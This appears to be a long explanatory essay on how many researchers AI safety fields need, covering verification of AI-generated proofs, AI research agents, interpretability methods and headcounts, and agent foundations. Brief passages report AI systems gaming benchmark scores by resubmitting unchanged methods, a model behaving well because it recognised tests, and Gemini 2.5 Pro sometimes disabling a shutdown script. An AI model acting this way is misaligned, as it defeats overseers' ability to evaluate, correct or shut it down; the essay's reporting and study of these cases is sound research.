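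OpenAI's own practice suggests that checking has fallen behind. For an earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and took responsibility for their correctness. According to Fakti, a company representative said that about half the results in the October release had come out without full verification. This was partly OpenAI's choice, since it could have published the verified half and held back the rest, as Alex Townsend of Cornell suggested.

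Understanding a proof takes even longer than checking it. OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the proof, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Two weeks after the announcement, James Maynard of Oxford said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof.

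In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the 166-page paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument. Mathematicians who were studying the paper to learn why the verified proof works may therefore have been reading another proof, which the computer hadn't checked.

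Later that month OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory. It is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, so for now those five people determine how soon other researchers can use the result.

AI research had a shortage of good reviewing before agents started writing papers. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

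Agents can do some of the reviewing. In the Kirgis study, AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, but both papers were bad, so the study couldn't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. Chen and colleagues used AI monitors to look for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The monitor that approved methods ran on the same model as the agents, so it could miss the same problems they did.

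*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is mainly concerned with shared blind spots. It argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so agents could produce convincing work with systematic mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice. Researchers may then stop looking for a solution because they wrongly think they have one. Lean offers little protection against this, because it can't check whether a precise statement captures what people meant by a safe system.

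### Do AI tools narrow what scientists study?

Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million research papers in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*. According to AAP's *AI is boosting scientific careers but shrinking studies*, they found signs of AI use in 310,957 papers, fewer than 1 per cent, and scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't. But they estimate that AI use reduced the range of topics studied by about 5 per cent and scientists' engagement with one another's work by 22 per cent. They call the result "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular topic but few build on one another's papers.

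Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, so AI probably didn't cause the whole threefold difference. The narrowing could have occurred because AI is easiest to use where data are plentiful. Either way, a young field rarely has large data sets and might lose potential recruits to subjects that do. The study covers AI tools in general and mostly predates research agents.

Agents can produce less conventional ideas. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model judged novel, the novelty score of the winning sycophancy method rose from 39 to 64. The human ideas scored 36. The new method did at least as well on the target the agents were optimising, but worse in a separate behavioural audit. On power-seeking, the same rule produced a method that did much better in the audit.

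### Priorities and newcomers

People still set most of the priorities. Chen and colleagues chose which faults to correct, and the authors in the Kirgis study wrote the questions. Mathematics may be an exception. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions in OpenAI's collection were so specialised that they doubted anyone at the company had thought of them. They suggested that the model had generated them. OpenAI didn't reply to the magazine on this point.

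Nobody seems to have measured whether agents can train newcomers. An agent that explains old papers might have helped students enter Thurston's foliation theory after its experts had left. But agents could also reduce recruitment. If an agent can do a student's work for $4 an hour, a laboratory leader may take on fewer students. Her output would rise while the field's reproduction number fell, and the decline would not show up in paper counts until the current researchers retired.

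### How many people does a field with agents need?

Much depends on how long results take to check. Suppose ten researchers each work 1,600 hours a year, and without agents each result takes 400 hours to produce and 40 to check.

| | Human hours per result | Results a year from ten people | People needed for 36 results a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 400 producing, 40 checking | 36 | 10 |
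| Agents do most of the production | 40 producing, 40 checking | 200 | 1.8 |
| The same, but checking takes three times as long | 40 producing, 120 checking | 100 | 3.6 |

In the second row, agents do 90 per cent of the production, but output rises less than sixfold because people still have to check everything. If the agents' papers are as hard to read as some of OpenAI's, output rises less than threefold. Adding more agents wouldn't help much at that point, since checking already takes three-quarters of everyone's time.

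In terms of labour alone, two to four people with AI agents could now do the work of ten. This reduces the number of people a field needs to get its first results, at least when a computer can run the experiments, but it reduces the minimum viable field size much less. In a field of two, each person has only the other as an independent checker. If one retires, the field loses half its people, and an agent doesn't supply a successor.

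The field is therefore short of people who can judge the work, rather than people who can do it. This could change as agents get better at reviewing, and it already has for proofs that a computer can check. Until it changes in other areas, a funder who buys agents for a small field should also pay people to check the agents' results, preferably not the people who directed the agents.

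## Has interpretability passed the size it needs?

Interpretability researchers study how neural networks produce their answers, which even the people who train the networks don't know in detail. They can often check a result by repeating the experiment on a copy of the same model. The field has grown from a handful of members in 2020 to hundreds now, so it is a useful case for asking what a young field gains by growing quickly.

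### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model processes a word, each of its layers represents that word as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Most of the numbers respond to several unrelated things, because a model has more concepts to store than numbers to store them in. Researchers therefore can't read the list as if each number stood for one concept.

An invented model that represents three concepts with two numbers shows the problem. French text adds 1 to the first number, legal language adds 1 to the second, and computer code subtracts 1 from both. A program with a French comment gives (0, −1), so someone who looked only at the first number would see no sign of French.

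A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the concepts. It converts each activation into a longer list, in which most entries are zero and none is negative, and then rebuilds the activation from that list as well as it can. For the program with the French comment, the longer list should read French 1, legal 0, code 1. Researchers train the autoencoder to make this quantity as small as possible:

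(squared error of the rebuilt activation) + λ(f1 + f2 + … + fn)

The entries f1 to fn are called features. The first part penalises a bad copy, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each activation becomes a confusing mix of many features if λ is too small, and the copy leaves out much of what the model represents if it is too large.

The autoencoder learns its features without labels, so researchers have to work out what each one means. They read the passages where a feature is strongest, guess at a label, and then turn the feature up or down to see whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect from that label.

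### From six authors to several hundred people

The modern field is usually dated from the Circuits articles in the online journal *Distill*. In the first, published in March 2020, Chris Olah and five co-authors described how parts of an image-recognition network work together, with detectors for wheels and windows feeding into a detector for cars. Olah later co-founded Anthropic, where his team turned to language models. In 2023 Anthropic and a separate group each applied sparse autoencoders to small language models. In 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

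Wiblin, who interviewed Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, said the field had grown from "a handful of researchers" to hundreds in five years. More exact figures involve a lot of guesswork. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time researchers, twice his estimate for 2022. He looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and publications, and then made an intuitive guess at how many researchers it had.

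The ten organisations McAleese labels as interpretability have 122 people in total. This includes all 40 people he counted at Anthropic, which also has teams working on other kinds of safety. It includes nobody from Google DeepMind, which he put in a general category. One reader noticed that his figures for past years had risen since his previous count, and suggested that the true total across all categories might still be 50 to 100 per cent higher. McAleese replied that a change of method explained part of the increase. If the reader is right and the undercount is proportionally the same for interpretability, the field has 183 to 244 people.

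Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts the work by topic instead of by employer. Its reviewers spent about two hours on each topic and say they are not specialists in most of them. These are the largest interpretability topics and two smaller ones:

| Topic | Full-time researchers | Papers and posts listed for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering of models | 100–200 | 33 |
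| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | 50–100 | 44 |
| Monitoring concepts inside models | 50–100 | 11 |
| Changing a model's behaviour through its activations | 20–100 | 15 |
| "Pragmatic" interpretability | 30–60 | 3 |
| How structure develops during training | 10–50 | 14 |

The 14 interpretability topics total 384 to 934 people, but many people are counted more than once because they work on several topics. Nanda, for example, is listed under five. Judging from both sources, probably between 150 and 500 people worked on interpretability full time in 2025. Neither source seems to have a 2026 edition yet.

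Interpretability papers are easier to count than interpretability researchers. Interpretability is the largest branch of AI safety at the three main machine-learning conferences, with roughly 650 accepted papers between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model made this count by sorting papers by title and abstract, and the count excludes the workshop papers, blog posts and company web pages where much of the field's work appears.

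### Does it have what other fields needed?

Interpretability no longer depends mainly on philanthropists. More than half of McAleese's 122 people worked at two companies, Anthropic and Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools. Arb Research says "everyone, roughly" pays for work on sparse autoencoders. Universities now work on interpretability too. In 2019, five of the nine AI safety papers at the main conferences had a visible link to a specialist safety organisation or funder. In the first half of 2026, about 150 of 954 did. These figures cover all of AI safety and miss some links, but they suggest most of the recent growth came from outside the original community.

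This is some evidence that the field has passed its growth minimum, but companies can change their minds quickly. Six of McAleese's ten organisations started in 2024, so they haven't yet been through a bad year. Nobody seems to have estimated the field's reproduction number. Doing so would require following newcomers long enough to see who stays and trains others.

The field is well supplied with shared tools. TransformerLens, which Nanda released in 2022, lets a researcher load a public model and read or change its activations with a few lines of code. Neuronpedia is a website for looking up features and the passages that activate them. Gemma Scope is a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its public Gemma 2 models and released for free in 2024. A student can therefore study millions of features without paying to train anything. Maintenance of these tools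 is less secure, as Decode Research, the non-profit behind Neuronpedia, had two people in McAleese's count.

Venues seem to have mattered less. *Distill* stopped publishing in 2021, a year after the first Circuits article, and the field kept growing. Anthropic publishes much of its research on its own website without outside peer review. Other researchers use general machine-learning conferences, which have hosted interpretability workshops, or meet at broader AI safety events. FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports that more than 300 researchers attended one such event in December 2025, where interpretability was one of several subjects.

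It is harder to say whether the field is connected in Bettencourt and Kaiser's sense, because nobody appears to have published an analysis of its co-authorship network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) is the best single sign that it is connected, with 29 authors from nearly 20 organisations, including rival companies. But a paper with 29 authors creates 406 co-authorship links, so it could make scattered groups look like a dense network. A useful analysis would have to check whether the groups stay connected when this paper is excluded.

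The survey also shows that researchers can agree on a list of problems without agreeing on which ones to work on. Nanda co-wrote it, and within a year his team had given up on the field's most ambitious goal.

### Google DeepMind changes course

That goal was to reverse-engineer a model almost completely, as an engineer might work out a circuit diagram from a finished chip. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that his team would instead use whatever methods worked on specific safety problems and test them on today's models.

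The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) say they spent much of 2024 on the method and judged progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations with few features. Their scores on this measure improved, but they couldn't say what a better score meant for understanding a model.

They learned more from tasks with a clear answer. For example, they predicted that a classifier built on a few features would handle unfamiliar data better than one built on raw activations, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were also poor at helping to remove knowledge from a model, though they were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. The team gave the method lower priority because it "didn't seem useful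 enough to justify the field's levels of investment".

Other critics doubt that the features are real parts of the model. Arb Research lists papers reporting that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, and that autoencoders find apparently meaningful features even in networks with random, untrained weights.

Steering, a simpler method than sparse autoencoders, has had an important success. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found none, because the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well as a result. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness. When they used steering to subtract it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better here, despite all the work that had gone into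 them.

Having hundreds of researchers did not make the field's most popular method succeed. The field's size and free tools may even have led too many of them to work on it. But a larger field may also have found the method's limits sooner, because many groups tested it on different tasks within about two years, while a field of ten people might still be trying to improve the method's reconstruction scores.

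### A result from July 2026

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) have since made a stronger case for ambitious work in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. Their method, the Jacobian lens, calculates how a small change to a middle-layer activation would affect the chance of each word appearing now or later. They average this effect over a thousand varied texts to separate a general readiness to mention a concept from effects specific to one passage. The lens then turns any activation into a ranked list of words.

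When researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 fake search results, the lists of words represented in the model included "fraud" and "injection", which its answer did not need to contain. The researchers could also change the model's behavior by editing these representations. They replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model then said that the passage was in French and named the franc as the country's old currency, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to do so. When the researchers suppressed all the strongest representations of this kind, the model could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning.

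The lens mainly finds concepts that correspond to a single token, a word or part of a word, and its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the model. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, note that the representations it finds account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in any layer. The lens therefore shows an important part of what the model is doing but leaves most of it unexplained, far short of complete reverse engineering.

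Anthropic invited that commentary, so it isn't fully independent, but in the same collection Nanda replicates some of the findings on a public model. *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face website, also reproduces a small example, and Neuronpedia now shows the lens's output for several public models. Outsiders could check at least part of the work quickly because the tools already existed.

### Headcount or access to large models?

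The July paper had 16 authors, all at Anthropic, according to Liang's slides on the paper (2026). The steering work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company could have done it, because it required access to the model's activations before release. The field's best-known results may therefore depend more on a few laboratories with their own large models than on the total number of researchers.

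Cost can limit interpretability work even in a large laboratory. When a Google DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, methods that use a model's activations were expensive to run on a model of that size. The team instead read the model's written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused the model. Once the prompt clearly stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

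But access to a large model isn't always necessary. The Jacobian lens refines the logit lens, a simpler method that an anonymous blogger introduced in 2020 using a public model. The later replications also used public models. A university group could probably have invented the Jacobian lens. Anthropic had a greater advantage in the parts of the study that compared its own model before and after the later stages of training, or that looked for hidden motives in safety tests.

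The wider field also trains people whom the large laboratories hire. Subhash Kantamneni, one of the 16 authors, had earlier written a paper with Max Tegmark of MIT on how language models do addition. Without interpretability research at universities, Anthropic would have had to train more of its recruits itself. So the total number of researchers may matter even when a few companies get most of the striking results, though nobody has measured how much.

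### Are there enough people?

By most definitions the field is big enough. Six authors wrote the first Circuits article, so the minimum for a first result was six at most. Interpretability now has hundreds of members, many employers and students in several universities, so it is probably also above its minimum viable size. One company could close its team without ending the field. It is less clear that more people would bring the field closer to its original aim. Wiblin reports that Nanda, who helped found the field, now thinks the most ambitious version is "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

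Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind don't want the field to shrink, however. In their post, they call on more researchers in companies and universities to join their pragmatic approach. They think too many people choose projects out of curiosity, so an additional researcher would do more good working on a practical problem. A critic who commented on the post argued that the older approach had dominated for years because of "genius worship", and that others should have foreseen the disappointment. On that view, the field had enough people but put too many of them on one idea.

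In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged more researchers in companies, universities and non-profits to work on interpretability, because he feared that AI systems would become very powerful before anyone could understand them. Anthropic has invested heavily in the field, so he has an interest in its reputation, but his argument doesn't depend on that. If time is short, even a field with steeply diminishing returns might be worth enlarging.

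Others worry more about what the new recruits would do. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done badly if they had considered only plans likely to produce useful results within ten years. Google DeepMind's team tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that when researchers judge interpretability by the same scores as simpler methods, work survives by scoring well, even if it explains nothing. Google DeepMind's team accepts that part of the field should keep doing basic research, but its members disagree about how large that part should be.

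This dispute is about how to divide researchers among approaches, and a larger field would make it easier to pursue several at once. In Zollman's model, everyone may drop a good idea after the same run of bad results. Interpretability has enough people to avoid this if some keep working on autoencoders or full reverse engineering while Google DeepMind's team does something else. A funder could help by supporting groups that disagree with the large laboratories and paying for the computing time those groups need to test the laboratories' claims on the biggest public models.

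## Does agent foundations have enough researchers?

Agent foundations is far smaller than interpretability and has a few dozen full-time researchers at most. These researchers ask, among other things, how an agent could reason about itself and whether it would keep its goals if it rewrote its own program. The work is mostly mathematics, so it doesn't require access to a large model. But the researchers have few ways to find out whether a result would help make an AI system safe.

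### One problem and one result

Suppose a computer hasn't yet calculated the 87,653rd digit of π. A sensible probability that the digit is a 7 would be about 10 per cent. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow that answer, because if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, the rules of arithmetic imply that it is, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

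Any real agent has this problem, because it has limited time to work out the implications of what it knows. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed a partial solution in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat each mathematical statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which traders can buy or sell the share.

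Bad probabilities then let traders make money. Suppose the reasoner gives 60 per cent to each of two statements that can't both be true. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 in total and will owe at most $1, making at least 20 cents. Or suppose the reasoner always gives 20 per cent to the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7. A trader who keeps selling those shares at 20 cents will pay out on about one in ten and make about 10 cents a share on average.

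A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. This applies only to traders whose strategies a computer can work out in a reasonable time. Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets the criterion. Roughly, it pools the traders into one firm and sets each day's prices so that the firm can gain almost nothing.

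They also proved that any reasoner that meets the criterion has many other good properties. It learns to give a probability of about 10 per cent to each possible value of a digit it can't predict, and it often recognises patterns in mathematics long before it can check them. It also develops accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, without the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

None of this is close to a usable program. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing power and has no way to direct its computation toward particular questions, and the proofs are mostly about its behavior in the very long run.

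The paper had five authors, all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950, and philosophers and computer scientists had since proposed many of the properties that the five authors proved. As with early quantum computing, a very small group got the result, but it relied on work from larger fields.

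### From one institute to scattered groups

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. According to MIRI's own account, it prioritized a new, more engineering-heavy kind of alignment research from 2017 to 2020. *Logical Induction* therefore appeared during the only four years when the field's largest employer made agent foundations its top priority.

MIRI (2024) reports that it began to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to public awareness and governance in 2023. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the institute had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt development of the most advanced AI. The agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers.

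The move took time away from their research. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that he had spent much of the first half of the year on the decision and then on grant and job applications. In August he still had no funding. But the work continued, and Arb Research lists new papers and posts for 2025 by Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, another former MIRI researcher.

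The remaining organisations are tiny. The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) consists of Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who are developing a mathematical theory of learning agents. Dovetail Research has about five people and has run a fellowship for newcomers. Dellago and others are starting AIXI Labs, named after a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) both funds and employs researchers in this area. Arb Research lists it as a funder of CORAL's research agenda, and estimates that 5 to 10 people, including AISI staff, work on proofs that a safety method would succeed given enough data and computing power. AISI also runs the Alignment Project, a grant fund that supports both theory and experiments.

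### Plenty of places to meet

The field has many meetings for its size. Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, has held a general conference every year since 2024. It planned for more than 100 people at the first conference and 150 to 200 at the one in August 2026. The 2025 conference, ODYSSEY, had its own proceedings, and Iliad is also helping to start an alignment journal.

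Most of the people at these conferences probably don't work on agent foundations. Iliad named 11 speakers when it announced the first one, and about three of them were known mainly for agent foundations. A more specialised series is much smaller. Its third meeting, at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, was planned for about 35 people (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025, *Announcing*). The topics still included logical induction, ten years after the paper on it.

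Iliad also trains newcomers through intensive courses of three or four weeks and fellowships of about three months. Iliad's *Announcement* lists agent foundations alongside other topics such as interpretability and learning theory, so graduates may join other fields. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many choose agent foundations.

Iliad hopes to create more groups like Timaeus, a non-profit that began in 2023. Timaeus uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how structure develops inside a neural network during training. This work is usually considered interpretability, but the interpretability and agent foundations communities overlap. For example, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helped announce the Carnegie Mellon meeting, and Arb Research lists him among the people who do Timaeus's kind of work.

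### How many researchers are there?

The latest estimates are for 2025 and come from the same two sources as those for interpretability.

| Source | What it covers | Full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | CORAL, Dovetail and Orthogonal, a one-person organisation | 8 |
| Arb Research | "Tiling agents", which modify themselves without losing their goals | 1–10 |
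| Arb Research | "Natural abstractions", a theory of how agents form concepts | 1–10 |
| Arb Research | CORAL's learning-theoretic agenda | 3 |
| Arb Research | Other agent foundations | No estimate, but eight people named |

The figure of 8 is about 1 per cent of the 604 technical safety researchers in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, and one-fifteenth of its count for interpretability. The count covers only organisations, so it leaves out independent researchers such as Garrabrant and Demski. The analysis also can't show how the field has changed, because it assumes that each organisation always had its current number of staff, which gives MIRI ten technical researchers in every year from 2000 to 2024.

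Arb Research's three estimates add up to between 5 and 23, with some people counted twice. Including its two topics on corrigibility (designing AI systems to accept correction) would raise the total to between 7 and 43. Arb Research's review names eight people under agent foundations but omits Cole Wyeth, who wrote or co-wrote at least four of the ten works listed there. A reader also found three apparently invented titles in an unrelated section, so some of the review's details may be unreliable.

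Probably between 10 and 40 people worked on agent foundations full time in 2025, judging from both sources and the size of the specialised meeting. The range is wide mainly because people disagree about what counts as agent foundations.

### Which minimums does it meet?

The field has clearly passed the minimum for a first result, which was five people at most for logical induction.

It is less certain that agent foundations is above the survival minimum. The field has continued for more than two years since the closure of MIRI's team, which had been its largest. That is a better test than most young fields have had, but two years is too short to show whether newcomers will replace the people who leave. If there are 20 researchers who stay for five years on average, the field needs four new ones a year. Iliad's courses could easily supply them, if someone pays them to do research afterwards.

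Agent foundations is well below its growth minimum. CORAL's funding in one recent year came from a British government research agency, a donor lottery, two philanthropic funds and MIRI. The ILIAD conferences are free and offer travel and accommodation help to those who need it. No company appears to sell anything based on the research, and few universities have posts for it. If donors and government funders lost interest, most of these researchers would probably have to find other work.

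Keeping the field going wouldn't cost much. CORAL spent about $400,000 that year on two researchers and their expenses. At that rate, 20 researchers would cost about $4 million a year.

### Too few people, or too few able people?

Progress in agent foundations may be slow because too few people work on the problems. If so, researchers should have promising questions that they don't have time for. CORAL seems to be in this position, since its two members list three main areas of research. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy sought money to hire a third person for about a year, but the appeal on the funding site Manifund raised nothing.

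Agent foundations may be short of salaries rather than researchers. Demski, an experienced researcher, wanted to continue but couldn't immediately find anyone to pay him. If his case is common, training more students would only increase the number of people looking for grants.

Others might say that the field needs better researchers rather than more of them. A comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* contrasts the Apollo programme, which employed about 400,000 people, with the law of gravitation, which one person worked out. If talent is the limit, a few people should produce most of the important work, and employers should have money for posts they can't fill.

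Wyeth's share of Arb Research's list fits the first prediction, though the list has only ten papers and posts and doesn't measure their quality. There is little evidence for the second prediction. Kosoy said that two of the most likely ways her project could fail were not finding a suitable researcher and hiring one who wasn't skilled enough, but nobody funded the position, so this was never tested.

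Iliad opened three extra groups of fellowships in 2026, partly because of the number and quality of its applicants (Iliad, 2026), which is some evidence against a shortage of talent. However, Iliad has an interest in describing its applicants favourably, and it selects them for mathematical strength, when the ability in shortest supply may be finding questions worth answering.

### Is there an agreed problem?

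A more pessimistic view is that extra researchers wouldn't help much because the field has no shared problem and no good way to measure progress. If so, we would expect newcomers to start separate projects instead of building on earlier ones, and experts to disagree about which results matter.

Arb Research divides this small field into several agendas, each with its own mathematics. Some criticism comes from within the field. Arb's listed critics of natural abstractions include Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, and Alfred Harwood, whom it also names under agent foundations. On the forums where much of the work appears, some of the researchers themselves say that it isn't yet a cohesive field, and readers complain that they can't find a clear explanation of it.

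Garrabrant and four colleagues described a similar difficulty in 2016. It wasn't clear what would count as a satisfactory solution to their problem, so researchers had drawn up lists of properties that a good reasoner should have. Garrabrant's group then found one criterion that implied many of those properties. Progress was possible without an agreed target, and part of it consisted of defining the problem better.

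The field also gets some feedback, because other mathematicians can check its proofs. The *Conference Program* of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, a leading conference, includes a paper by Kosoy. But reviewers there judge whether a theorem is correct and interesting to learning theorists, not whether it would help control a powerful AI system. With more researchers, the field would probably produce more correct theorems without getting much better at telling which ones matter.

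If weak feedback is the obstacle, theories that researchers can test on real models should attract people more easily. Timaeus fits this prediction, with about eight people two years after it began, as many as CORAL, Dovetail and Orthogonal combined. But it is only one organisation, and funders may have preferred it for other reasons.

Of these explanations, a lack of paid posts and a lack of feedback on relevance have the most evidence. A grant for CORAL's third researcher would directly address the lack of posts, but it would help with relevance only if that researcher could connect the theory to something others can test or use.

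### Will experiments be enough?

Some researchers may think agent foundations is small because AI developers don't need it. If they are right, experimental methods should keep working as AI systems become more capable, and developers should have little use for results such as logical induction.

So far, AI developers have made little visible use of the theory. At FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that many theoretical proposals remain disconnected. He suggested how to make theoretical work more useful to people who run experiments, but did not suggest that researchers should abandon it.

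Experimental methods have a mixed record. Anthropic had trouble testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Nanda has doubts about interpretability. These are reasons to want something more than experiments, but they don't show that agent foundations can provide it. Experimental success with today's models wouldn't prove the theory unnecessary either, since much of it concerns systems more capable than any that exist.

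### Is there enough time?

MIRI attributed its change of course to a lack of time rather than a lack of researchers. It doubted that anyone would solve alignment soon enough, so it chose to campaign for a halt to frontier AI development. Iliad also believes that time is short, but concludes that the field should bring in new people as quickly as possible.

Past progress gives some support to MIRI's view. MIRI already had a team and an established literature to build on, yet *Logical Induction* appeared three years after MIRI made the subject its priority. A student who starts in 2026 might need about that long to produce anything comparable, and other researchers would then need time to turn it into a method that works on real systems. New recruits would be more useful if governments slowed AI development, because the field would have longer to benefit from their work.
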